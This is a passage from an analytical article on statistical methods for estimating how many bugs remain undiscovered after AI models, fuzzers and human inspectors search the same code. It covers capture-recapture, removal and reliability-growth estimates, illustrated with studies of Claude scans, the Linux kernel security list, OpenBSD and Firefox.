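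With four or more inspectors, the estimators that allow for differences in difficulty had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four inspectors and the jackknife estimator. Chao's estimators were often closer to the truth on average, but they were sometimes far too high. The worst estimate for a team of three was fifteen times the true total. The number of defects mattered less than the number of inspectors, and the estimates improved little beyond about twelve defects.

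Because most of the errors are in the same direction, Briand and colleagues tried multiplying every estimate for teams of two and three by a correction factor based on past inspections. This failed. The factor also multiplied the random error, raising the variance of the jackknife for two inspectors 3.7-fold. The corrected estimates were still far too low for some documents and well above the truth for others. Calibrating an estimate for AI finders on one codebase and applying it to another would probably fail in the same way, because the size of the error depends on the mix of easy and hard bugs.

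El-Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about using two inspectors. In their simulations, Chapman's estimate usually led to better decisions about whether to inspect a document again than the common practice of never doing so, though the decisions were often right less than 70% of the time. A decision can also be right when the estimate is wrong. Suppose a team has found 20 of 30 defects and its target is 57%. An estimate of 24 total defects is 20% too low, but the team still correctly concludes that it has reached its target. Measuring a finder's recall requires an accurate total, so the errors that Briand and colleagues found are the better guide.

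Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method*, describe a test in which people inspected programs written in C and the standard estimates were too high rather than too low. Briand and colleagues report that this happened because the inspectors had already found nearly all the defects. An estimate can't be lower than the number already found, so almost any error had to be upwards.

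Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, reviewed the field a decade after the Bell Labs work. Most of the evaluations they classified recommended the jackknife, but they found little experience of using the methods in practice. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) later used data from 73 inspectors, far more than earlier studies, and found that another family of estimators did better. These estimators use an estimate of "sample coverage", which is roughly the share of all bugs' combined catch probability that belongs to bugs already found. The best estimator evidently depends on the data, so the best one for NASA's documents may not be the best for AI finders searching a browser.

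The tests with known defects may also have been too easy. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argue that the methods need testing on naturally occurring defects before anyone relies on them in real development. The defects in the NASA experiments were real mistakes that researchers had found and put back into the documents, so the known totals left out any defects that nobody had ever found. If those are the hardest to find, as seems likely, the estimates fall further below the true number of defects than the tests suggest.

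## Do AI finders overlap in a way these estimates can use?

Briand and colleagues recommended at least four inspectors, which is a lot of skilled people to hire for one piece of code. An AI finder can search the same snapshot five times in an afternoon, so repeated captures are much easier to get. But two runs of one model may be more like one inspector reading the code twice than like two inspectors, and their overlap could then be high no matter how many bugs are left.

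### One model, five scans

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk measured how well repeated scans of ten small JavaScript applications agree. Five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models each scanned every application five times with the same prompt. Snyk's own static analyser also scanned each application five times, for 300 scans in total, and its 44 findings served as a reference list.

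The models also reported 161 distinct findings that were not on the list. Half of them appeared in only one of the five scans:

| Scans that reported the finding | Findings |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 80 |
| 2 of 5 | 24 |
| 3 of 5 | 23 |
| 4 of 5 | 12 |
| 5 of 5 | 22 |

Chao's lower bound uses only the first two rows and the total. It gives 161 + (4/5) × 80² / (2 × 24), or about 268, so at least 107 findings would still be missing.

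Nobody confirmed the 161 findings, so that figure can't be read as a count of bugs. A model's random mistakes rarely recur, so most of them fall in the first row, the one-off findings, and the formula squares that row's count. If 40 of the 80 one-off findings were false alarms and all the other findings were real, the bound would be 148, with only 27 bugs missing. Removing a quarter of the findings would therefore lower the estimated number of unseen bugs by three quarters.

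Discarding findings that appear only once would not help, since hard bugs also tend to appear once. Recurrence also doesn't prove that a finding is real. In one application, all 25 model scans reported an SQL injection in a function that only prints its input and never uses a database. In another, all 25 reported an SQL injection that is probably real and that Snyk's analyser had missed. Tal and colleagues count each configuration's findings separately, so these two reports probably account for ten of the 22 findings in the last row.

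Splitting the findings by configuration reveals a deeper problem. The last column applies the first-order jackknife to each one:

| Configuration | Findings outside the list | Seen in one scan only | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 Medium | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 High | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Max | 36 | 17 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 60 | 37 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 High | 54 | 25 | 74 |

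All five configurations searched the same code, but the estimates from their repeated scans range from 5 to 90, which is too wide a spread if the scans were measuring what was in the code. Repeating one finder's scans estimates how many different things that finder would eventually report, which can be far more or far less than the number of bugs.

### Scans that agree and are still wrong

The reference list allows a better test, because we know its length. Claude Opus 4.6 Medium matched 25 of the 44 entries, and all 25 turned up in every scan. Every formula in the previous section would therefore estimate a total of 25 with none left to find, but the scans missed 19 entries. Some of those 19 may not be real flaws, since the list is one analyser's output. The models often reported one example of a repeated mistake and left out the others.

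*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports that older models also stop early. Qwen2.5-72B had a recall of 91% on C files with one flaw each, but only 39% on files with nine. Stopping early doesn't necessarily make the estimate wrong. Suppose a model reports three of a file's nine flaws on each run. If it picks them at random, two runs will share one flaw on average, and that overlap gives the correct estimate, 3 × 3 / 1 = 9. If it picks the same three every time, the estimate is 3 × 3 / 3 = 3.

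An erratic finder can therefore be more informative than a steady one. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to find one known flaw in each of four WordPress plugins. It used five prompts, which makes 20 tasks per model, and ran each task three times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result all three times on 19 of the 20 tasks. Its detection rates imply that it solved nine tasks every time, one task twice and the other ten never. Since it solved no task exactly once, Chao's bound would add nothing to the ten it solved, even though it missed ten others.

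Qwen 3.5 solved only seven tasks per run, but it was consistent on just half of them. Its three runs together must have solved at least 11 tasks, more than Gemini's three runs did. An observer could also have inferred from Qwen's inconsistency that a single run was missing a lot.

Switching models would not have revealed every flaw either, because one of the four was missed in all 90 attempts, by models from five companies. The plugin cleaned a visitor's input and then made it dangerous again by altering it. The models that examined this code ruled out an attack because of the cleaning step. An attack also needs a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to skip the code. The free version of Semgrep, a static analyser, missed the flaw too.

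### Why a shared blind spot makes the estimate too low

Suppose finder B has recall r on all the bugs in the code and recall r′ on the bugs that finder A found. The overlap is then r′ times the length of A's list, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate comes out at roughly

N × r / r′

If B does better on A's bugs than on bugs in general, which is called positive dependence, r′ is larger than r and the estimate is too low.

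Suppose there are 100 bugs, and A and B can't find 60 of them because they run on the same model. Each independently finds 75% of the other 40, so each list has 30 bugs, with 22.5 on both lists on average. The estimated total is then 30 × 30 / 22.5 = 40, which is the number of bugs the model can find. More runs of the same model would narrow the interval around 40 without moving it towards 100.

A finder that catches 30% of the bugs both inside and outside the blind spot would also find 30 bugs, but only 9 of them would be on A's list. Using it in place of B makes the estimate 100. It finds no more bugs than B, but it gives a better estimate because its misses are unrelated to A's.

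Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, demonstrated this with AI agents' activity logs instead of bugs. The test system replayed recorded agent sessions and knew the true number of actions. During each run, an outage hit the software that delivers both of the main logs, so both lost records from the same period. Theodoro then applied Chapman's formula to two different pairs of lists:

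| Lists compared | Runs in which the 95% interval held the true number |
|---|---|
| The two logs | 10 of 277 |
| Either log, and a record of the final state | 250 of 277 |

The final state is what the agents' work left behind, such as changed records and sent messages. About two fifths of the actions were missing from it, mostly because later actions had overwritten or undone them, but the outage didn't affect it. A wider interval raised the second result to 269. Theodoro also found that nothing in the estimates showed when they had failed, so somebody has to judge the dependence between the lists from how they were made.

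### Different prompts as different inspectors

Changing the prompt is one way to get variety from a single model. Daishiro Hirashima's VSAT, a 2026 preprint, uses capture-recapture to estimate how complete an AI security audit of a web application is. Several audits examine the same application through different "lenses", and Theodoro explains that each lens counts as one capture occasion. According to Theodoro, VSAT counts kinds of finding, so its total may differ from the number of separate bugs maintainers have to fix.

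Using different lenses can make two audits less alike, but it can easily make them too different. Suppose an application has 50 login flaws and 50 injection flaws, and each of two lenses catches 80% of one kind and 10% of the other, with each lens better at a different kind. Both find 45 flaws, 8 of which are the same, so the estimated total is about 253 instead of 100. This is negative dependence, where a bug on one list is less likely than usual to be on the other. Takamatsu and colleagues describe a real example from an earlier experiment on citations, in which one search looked for labels and the other for names. They report that only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, because authors tend to use one or the other.

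The lenses in VSAT all depend on a language model, so they may also miss the same flaws, which would lower the estimate. If the model in the example could not detect another 150 flaws, the true total would be 250, and the estimate of 253 would be close only because two large errors cancelled. A design like VSAT's therefore needs to be tested on applications with a known number of flaws before its estimates can be used to measure recall. Lenses that each cover every kind of flaw but approach the code differently would at least avoid the worst of the negative dependence.

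### Duplicate reports on the Linux kernel list

Outside experiments, the overlap between AI finders shows up as duplicate reports. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer, as saying that the kernel's security mailing list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier. By spring 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau was also seeing duplicates every day, which had never happened before, with two people finding the same bug using the same or slightly different tools.

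In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

The duplicates may mean that the kernel is running out of bugs, since independent searchers will keep finding the same ones if few are left. Torvalds instead attributes them to similar tools finding similar bugs. In that case, the kernel could still contain a great many bugs that none of these tools find.

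A rough calculation shows why duplicate reports can't establish how many bugs there are. If k reports each land at random on one of N equally findable bugs, the expected number of matching pairs is k(k − 1)/(2N). At 7.5 reports a day, k is 225 a month, so one matching pair a day would mean that N is about 840. But we would expect about the same number of pairs if half the reports came from 210 easy bugs and the other half were spread over 100,000 hard ones. Almost all the duplicates would come from the easy bugs, so there could be ten thousand or a million hard ones without a visible change in the number of pairs.

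The number of duplicates also depends heavily on the volume of reports. At the old rate of about 11 reports a month, the same 840 bugs would have produced one matching pair every fifteen months. Twenty times as many reports produce over 400 times as many matching pairs. So duplicates could have gone from almost unknown to daily with no change in the number of bugs or in how similar the tools were.

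When finders overlap heavily, a different kind of finder can help show whether few bugs are left or the others share a blind spot. It should mostly find bugs already reported in the first case and plenty of new ones in the second. The developers of Zeek, a network monitoring program, had long fuzzed their code through OSS-Fuzz. *90 Days Later* (Typanski, 2026) describes how they began scanning it with OpenAI's models in April 2026 and had published 74 security advisories by the end of November. The advisories came from several initiatives, so the models may not account for all 74. Still, an estimate of Zeek's remaining bugs based on the overlap between two fuzzers could have been badly wrong.

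The number of reports and the similarity of the tools seem enough to explain most of the duplicates for the kernel. Duplicates will be harder to interpret from now on, because the project now wants AI-found bugs reported in public, which Torvalds justifies by calling them "pretty much by definition not secret". Later searchers can see what others have reported, so their finds are no longer independent. Even before this change, some researchers were reporting bugs that the maintainers had fixed weeks earlier, so they weren't all searching the same version.

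### How often did people find the same bug?

Long before AI finders existed, researchers argued about how often different people find the same vulnerability, because governments keep some vulnerabilities secret for their own use. If someone else is likely to find the same flaw soon, keeping it secret leaves everybody exposed for little benefit.

Two studies from 2017 estimated quite different rates of rediscovery. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL to estimate that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are discovered independently at least twice within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, used a private collection of more than 200 exploits (working attacks on undisclosed flaws) to estimate that outsiders discover about 5.7%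 of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies started with bugs from different sources. A vendor's records contain many bugs that ordinary searchers find easily, so other searchers will find them too. People who build exploits for long-term use have good reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to notice. Ablon and Bogart could also count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would miss a second group that found a flaw and kept it secret.

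The example pool shows how large the first effect can be. A finder identical to the original rediscovers 41 (82%) of the original's 50 bugs. In the same code, the same finder rediscovers 7 (23%) of the 30 bugs found by the specialist, which is good at hard bugs and poor at easy ones.

A rediscovery rate is thus the second searcher's recall on the first searcher's bugs, the r′ in the formula above. It can't be used as recall on all bugs, and neither 2017 figure should transfer to AI finders. On the kernel list, even one duplicate a day among five to ten reports would be 10% to 20%. That resembles the yearly figure from *Taking Stock*, but here searchers found the same bugs within a few months at most, and Torvalds's complaint suggests the real share may be higher.

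### Which finders to pair

Any two AI finders will differ somewhat. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test in which Claude Opus and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 succeeded on opposite cases when reading whole files. Trend Micro cites research in which different frameworks shared less than half of the tasks they solved. To judge whether finders are unlike, we need to compare their overlap with what their separate success rates would produce by chance. Two independent finders that each solve two thirds of the tasks, for example, would share exactly half of the tasks that at least one of them solves.

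Using different models is still better than running one model twice. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* recommends using two models for practical reasons, since a second run can turn up entirely different results. In an earlier Semgrep test, three identical runs on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, according to *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*. For the estimate, all of one finder's runs should be pooled into a single list that counts as one capture. The pooled list will contain more bugs, so its overlap with the next finder's list will be more stable. Pooling also prevents a finder's agreement with itself from being mistaken for completeness.

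A fuzzer differs more from an AI model than another AI model does. It finds mostly crashes, but that alone doesn't rule it out, because only one of the two finders has to be equally likely to find any bug. If an AI finder caught crashes and logic errors equally well, the share of the fuzzer's crashes that it also found would be a fair estimate of its recall on all bugs. If it is better at finding crashes, the estimate of N will be too low. A person who looks for logic errors can find some of the bugs the fuzzer misses. The WordPress flaw on which 90 AI attempts failed was in the test because someone had already found and published it.

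### How to count the overlap

Whoever compares the lists should match bugs by root cause, and Kim and colleagues' single-fix rule works well for this. Tal and colleagues matched the extra findings by type, file and line, so if a model reported the same flaw on a neighbouring line in its second scan, the flaw would have counted as two findings, each seen only once. Snyk (2026) acknowledges that a different matching rule would change the percentages.

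Matching too loosely causes the opposite error. If two lists each contain a different SQL injection, and someone counts them as one flaw because they have the same type, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. In one of Theodoro's simulated tests, matching records by what an action did, instead of by a unique identifier, cut the share of intervals that contained the true number from 95% to 40%.

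Reported bugs have to be confirmed before they are counted, using the same standard for every list. Using a second model as the judge costs less than using people, but models share errors in judging too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when language models checked cases another automated judge had confidently got wrong, they repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Those models rated text rather than bug reports, but a model checking bug reports could plausibly accept a false alarm that all 25 scans had reported. A test that reproduces the bug doesn't have this weakness.

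*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) counts a match with a known flaw toward recall only after a person has confirmed it, and presents the result as a lower bound. That bound works when the total number of flaws comes from a list of known flaws, but not when the total is estimated from confirmed findings.

The safest number to publish is the count of distinct confirmed bugs. For finders A and B in the previous section, that count was 42, so A's recall was at most 30/42, or 71%, however dependent the two finders were. If A and B are similar and neither avoided the other's part of the code, the overlap estimate of 60 bugs implies that A's recall was probably at most 30/60, or 50%.

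## Does a falling discovery rate mean the bugs are running out?

When a project fixes bugs as reports come in, the next finder can't find them again, so there is no overlap to measure. But we can still compare how many bugs each search finds. If one search finds 80 bugs and an equally thorough search after the fixes finds 60, the code probably has noticeably fewer bugs than before, and we can use the size of the drop to estimate how many are left.

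### Two searches with fixes in between

In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) borrows a method from wildlife biology to answer this question and calls it "removal-capture". Someone hunts frogs in a pond for a fixed time, keeps the catch out of the pond, and later hunts again for the same length of time.

Suppose the code has N bugs and a search catches each one with probability p. The search finds n₁ = pN bugs on average. After the fixes N − n₁ bugs remain, so an equal search finds n₂ = p(N − n₁). Dividing n₂ by n₁ gives 1 − p, which means that the drop alone is enough to work out p. Then

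N = n₁ / p = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

In Geer's example, the first hunt catches 78 frogs and the second catches 57. The second catch is 27% smaller, so each hunt must catch about 27% of the frogs left in the pond, and the pond held about 290 at the start.

This is the overlap estimate in another form. If nobody had fixed the bugs from the first search, an equally good second search would have found about n₁ bugs, and n₁ − n₂ of them would have been repeats, so the drop can be used as the overlap. Like the overlap estimate, the formula assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find. It also assumes that the finder, the effort and the rest of the code stay the same between searches.

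Aggarwal and Singh of HackerOne illustrate the formula with two invented cases. In one, two teams of human testers search a program in turn and find 80 and then 60 vulnerabilities, which gives an estimated total of 320. In the other, an AI system finds 800 and then 720, which gives 8,000. Aggarwal and Singh conclude from the contrast that older methods found only a small share of the vulnerabilities. That may well be true of real software, but invented numbers aren't evidence for it.

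The two cases show how much the estimate depends on the finder. If the teams and the AI system had searched the same program, it couldn't contain both 320 and 8,000 vulnerabilities, so 320 could only be the number that testers like those could find. Surprisingly, the implied catch probability is higher for the teams, at 25% of their 320, than for the AI system, at 10% of its 8,000.

The larger estimate is also much less certain, because the formula divides by a small difference between two large numbers. The usual formula for its variance is

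n₁²n₂²(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ − n₂)⁴

which gives a standard error of about 140 for the 320 and about 3,500 for the 8,000. If the AI system's second search had found 745 vulnerabilities instead of 720, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would have been 11,600.

The formula gives an impossible result for Firefox. Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 271 in April, and 22² / (22 − 271) is about −2. A negative total means at least one assumption failed, and here the model, the harness and the effort had all changed. The two counts are also in different units, because the 22 were separate CVEs, while Mozilla grouped the 271 bugs with others into three rollup CVEs. Counting CVEs both times would give 22 and then at most 3. The estimated total would then be 25, as though the two searches had found every vulnerability in Firefox.

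A negative estimate is obviously wrong, but other errors are harder to notice. If the second human team in the HackerOne example had put in less effort and found 40 vulnerabilities instead of 60, the estimate would have halved to 160 and still looked plausible.

### Reliability-growth models

If we know when each bug turned up, we can fit a curve to the dates instead of comparing two totals. Software engineers have developed many such curves since the 1970s. They are called reliability-growth models because a program should fail less often as people fix its bugs.

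In the Jelinski-Moranda model, from 1972, a program starts with N bugs, and each has the same chance φ of being found in any unit of time. Developers fix each bug as soon as it is found, without adding new ones. After k fixes, the discovery rate is φ(N − k), and the average wait for the next bug is 1 divided by that rate. With 20 bugs and φ = 0.01 per hour, the first takes 5 hours on average and the last takes 100. To fit the model, we choose the N and φ that make the observed waits most likely.

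In the Goel-Okumoto model (1979), the expected number of bugs found by time t is N(1 − e^(−bt)), where b is a constant. The actual number varies around this average as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a given average rate. The expected discovery rate is proportional to the expected number of bugs left, so it falls as bugs are found. Over equal periods, each period's expected count is the same fraction of the one before, so with two periods the model gives the removal formula.

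The Musa-Okumoto model (1984) drops the assumption that every fix lowers the rate by the same amount. The early fixes remove bugs that turn up often, so they lower it the most. If λ₀ is the starting rate and m the expected number found so far, the rate is λ₀e^(−θm), where θ sets how quickly it falls. Solving for m gives

m = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt)

which grows more and more slowly but never stops.

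| Model | Rate of discovery | Bugs found if the search never ends |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | φ(N − k) after k fixes | N |
| Goel-Okumoto | Nbe^(−bt) at time t | N on average |
| Musa-Okumoto | λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt) at time t | No limit |

The discovery rate can fall whether a program has a few bugs left or an endless supply of increasingly obscure ones. To tell which, we have to look at how the rate falls, but the two curves can look much alike over a short stretch of noisy data.

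### Why time has to mean effort

In all three models, t should measure search effort rather than calendar time. Suppose a team finds 40 bugs in 1,000 hours of searching in January and 20 bugs in 500 hours in February. The number of bugs found per month has halved, and the removal formula gives a total of 80, with 20 left. But the team found one bug every 25 hours in both months, so there is no sign that the bugs are running out.

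Growing effort causes the opposite mistake, because it can raise the discovery rate even as the bugs run out. If a program has 1,000 bugs and its searchers catch 5% of those present in one month, 10% in the next and 20% in the third, they find 50, 95 and 171 bugs. The rate more than triples while the program loses almost a third of its bugs. This weakens Stenberg's use of curl's rate of bug fixes as a sign of how many bugs remain, because better tools can keep that rate high for some time while the number of bugs drops.

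Records of fixes have a similar problem. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) looked for diminishing returns in the vulnerability fixes of Mozilla and two web servers, Apache httpd and Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could mean that developers had moved to other work, though they may have moved because there was less to fix.

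For an AI finder, effort could mean tokens, completed runs or money, as long as the model, harness and prompts stay the same. A million tokens from a new model isn't the same amount of searching as a million from the old one, so the discovery curve has to start again when the model changes.

### New code keeps the rate up

The models also assume that nobody adds bugs. Suppose programmers add 10 bugs a month to a project, and a finder catches half of the bugs present each month. The number of bugs settles at 20 just before each search, and the finder catches 10 of them. If the finder catches only 5%, the bugs build up to 200 before each search, and it still catches 10 a month. In both cases, the discovery rate levels off at the rate programmers add bugs, regardless of the finder's skill, so you can't tell from that rate whether 10 bugs remain after each search or 190.

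Geer suggests treating a product's stream of patches as a removal process. A steady rate of patches over the years might then mean that vulnerabilities are so plentiful that removing some makes no visible difference. But we would also expect a steady rate if the project had few vulnerabilities and searchers kept up with the new ones.

One way around this is to choose a version of the program and count only the bugs that were already in it. This removes bugs introduced later from the curve, although searchers may still neglect the old code because they are busy with new code.

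### Did OpenBSD run out of vulnerabilities?

The best-known attempts to find such a decline in real software reached different conclusions. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether all the work of finding and publishing vulnerabilities was reducing the number left. If it wasn't, publishing them mainly helped attackers, who could use each one against people who had not yet installed the fix. Rescorla took data from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, and looked closely at four operating systems:

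| System | Released | Vulnerabilities found by May 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 |

Rescorla found no significant decline in any individual program with either a straight line or a Goel-Okumoto curve, and the curve could not be fitted for Windows NT. A separate trend test did show a significant decline, but only at the very end of each series, where he considered the data too incomplete to trust. When he grouped vulnerabilities from many programs by the year they entered the code, the discovery rate clearly declined for 1999 but not for 1997, 1998 or 2000. Pooling all the vulnerabilities, which exaggerates any decline, gave a curve in which the discovery rate halves about every 2.8 years. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate.

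Two years later, Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD in *Milk or Wine*. The developers of this operating system had long made security a priority. Ozment and Schechter did not trust ICAT's data on which versions a flaw affected, so they traced each vulnerability through the project's version history to find out when it entered the code. They counted 140 vulnerabilities reported from May 1998 to November 2005. Of these, 87 were "foundational", meaning they were already in version 2.3, the release at the start of the study.

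Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The 95% intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. But the decline was slow. Finding half of the foundational vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years, and probably longer, since some surely remain undiscovered.

People found roughly 21 vulnerabilities a year in OpenBSD during the first seven release cycles, which lasted about six months each, and 17 a year during the remaining eight. The rate for foundational vulnerabilities, the ones in old code, fell from 16 a year to 8. A curve of all the reports would have hidden most of this decline, because new versions kept introducing new vulnerabilities.

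Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability-growth models, and only Musa's logarithmic model fitted acceptably. In that model, the expected discovery rate fell from 0.051 vulnerabilities a day to 0.024. They also used it to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities, which would mean about 129 in total and 42 left.

That percentage is hard to interpret because the logarithmic model, in its usual form, has no finite total, and Ozment and Schechter don't give the formula they used. If we continue the model's curve from their two daily rates, people would find the other 42 in about six years and would then still be finding about six a year. The removal formula, applied to the 58 and the 28, gives a total of 112, or 25 left. But it assumes an exponential decline, and Ozment and Schechter report that exponential models didn't fit. So the data are much better evidence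 for a falling rate than for any particular number of vulnerabilities left.

OpenBSD's discovery rate fell by half about every 3.6 years. FreeBSD had too few vulnerabilities to show whether the two studies conflict. The same decline would have split its 39 vulnerabilities into about 22 in the first half of the period and 17 in the second, a difference that chance could easily hide. Windows NT had 111 over nearly seven years, which the same decline would have split into about 73 and 38. Its fitted line sloped slightly upwards instead, so the OpenBSD result probably doesn't apply to Windows NT.

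Neither study could measure search effort. Rescorla's only indicator of it was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was the quantity under study. Ozment and Schechter point out that reports don't record how many people looked, for how long or with what skill. Windows NT could have had fewer and fewer vulnerabilities left while more people searched for them, and some of the decline in OpenBSD discoveries may have come from people losing interest in its older code.

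In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both programs were becoming more secure, with fewer and fewer residual vulnerabilities. Their 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities did not include the 15- and 20-year-old bugs that Mozilla's AI pipeline later uncovered, although those bugs were in Firefox throughout the study. The decline by 2020 was in the kinds of vulnerability that people and tools could find at the time.

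### The chance that the next test finds something new

There is a way to predict the near future without assuming that all bugs are equally easy to find. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through the story of Alan Turing and the German Enigma cipher. Turing and his colleague I. J. Good wanted to know how likely the next item in a sample was to be of a kind they had never seen. If n is the number of items so far and f₁ the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

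chance that the next item is new ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, suppose each test of a program shows one kind of behaviour, and f₁ of the n tests showed a behaviour that no other test did. Only those f₁ tests would have found something new if they had come last. The next test should therefore have a chance of nearly f₁/n of finding something new.

Böhme applied this to fuzzing by treating each input as a sampled animal and each behaviour of the program as a species. A species can be a bug, a branch in the code or a whole path through the program. If a fuzzer has tried ten million inputs and 50 paths have each been taken exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in ten million, or 1 in 200,000.

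Researchers call the chance that the next input triggers an unknown bug the residual risk. When a fuzzer has found no bugs, counting bugs gives f₁ = 0 and an estimated residual risk of zero, however short the search. Counting paths helps here. If triggering an unknown bug means taking a new path, the residual risk can't be higher than the chance of taking a new path, so the Good-Turing estimate of that chance serves as an upper limit. The limit can fail for bugs on paths the fuzzer has already taken. For example, two inputs can make the program run exactly the same lines, but only the one with an unusually large number may cause a crash.

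A low residual risk per input can also add up to a large risk over many inputs. A fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second tries 86 million in a day. If each input has a 1 in 100 million chance of revealing a bug, the fuzzer has up to a 58% chance of finding one within a day.

Fuzzers don't sample at random either. Most keep inputs that reached new code and build on them, so their chance of finding something new changes during the run. Böhme tested the estimators on six programs with AFL, a widely used fuzzer of this kind, for a combined 8.2 months. The estimators' bias was reasonably low and shrank as AFL ran more inputs.

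Later work found a larger problem with estimates that count branches. A single input usually runs many branches, so the estimate gives the average number of new branches per input, which can be far higher than the chance that an input finds any. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which the hundredth input is the first to enter a long, rarely visited section. The number of branches and other pieces of code seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated "probability" becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21. The paper instead counts the inputs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3/100, or 3%.

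On eight real programs, the corrected estimate had a median error one fifth as large as the original's. Lee and Böhme calculate that someone using the original estimate to decide when to stop would waste seven times as much testing time. The original overstates the risk, so it leads people to continue testing too long.

We could treat each full run of an AI finder as one test. If eight identical finders search the example pool with no fixes in between, about 19 bugs will be found by only one of them. The estimate for a ninth run is then 19/8, or about 2.4 new bugs, and the true average is 2.2. The forecast is good even though the pool contains both easy and hard bugs. But about 22 bugs are still unfound at that point, and we can't work out that total from a forecast for the next run.

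The forecast also applies only to the same kind of searcher. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes residual risk as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. An attacker with a better AI model than the defender's doesn't meet that condition.

Good-Turing estimates depend on finding the same bug more than once, so they work best when nobody fixes the bugs during the search. Shape of Code (2023), a blog on software engineering data, notes that fuzzing researchers used to fix the bugs but now generally leave them in place. In one experiment, thousands of runs by eight fuzzers on the image library JasPer kept hitting the same 77 mistakes. Leaving bugs in place wastes computing time, since many fuzzers stop when the program crashes, and it can hide bugs that lie further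 on. Fixing a common crash may therefore make other bugs easier to find, which would violate the removal formula's assumption that the catch probability stays constant.

### Why each new bug costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk's finding that each additional bug may require doubling the number of machines comes from more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. They simulated thousands of machines by dividing the recorded time of each discovery by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines would share the work perfectly, so real machines would do worse.

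Their explanation builds on the formula for a fuzzer's catch probability, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and on how much q differs between bugs. Suppose that one input in a thousand triggers the first bug, one in two thousand the next, one in four thousand the next, and so on. A thousand inputs will probably find the first bug, and each doubling of that number will add about one more. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the number of bugs found per hour follows the Musa-Okumoto curve, falling roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the time spent. The rate falls towards zero even though the supply of bugs in this example never ends.

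Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that fuzzes for a month on 25,000 machines and finds nothing, then uses a hundred times as many machines and finds five critical bugs. Once the company has fixed those, an attacker who wanted to find five more within a month would need a hundred times as many again, or 250 million machines. Bugs remain in this example, and the company is protected by the number of machines needed to find them. That protection lasts only as long as attackers have to use the same kind of fuzzer.

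The curve can also steepen. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL on the library libxml2 for three months, coverage grew by a steady amount with each doubling of running time, then suddenly sped up. Extending the early part of the curve would have underestimated the later growth. Nobody seems to have established whether AI finders follow the same law as fuzzers. An agent can reason its way to an input that a fuzzer would almost never generate by chance, so the bugs that are hardest for a fuzzer to find may be easy for an agent.

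### The same code can give two different curves

The example pool shows that a falling count can be badly misleading. For each pair of consecutive searches by the original finder, the next table gives the result of the removal formula plus the number of bugs found before that pair.

| Search | Bugs found | Found so far | Estimated total | Actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | | 50 |
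| 2 | 9 | 59 | 61 | 41 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 63.5 | 68 | 36.5 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 67.2 | 84 | 32.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 70.5 | 97 | 29.5 |

After three searches, the finds have dropped from 50 to 9 to 4.5, and the formula suggests that about 5 bugs remain, but there are actually about 36. If a different finder with a catch probability of 0.5 on the hard bugs then searches the same code, it finds about 18, four times as many as the original finder's last search. Someone who plotted only the counts might think the code had become worse.

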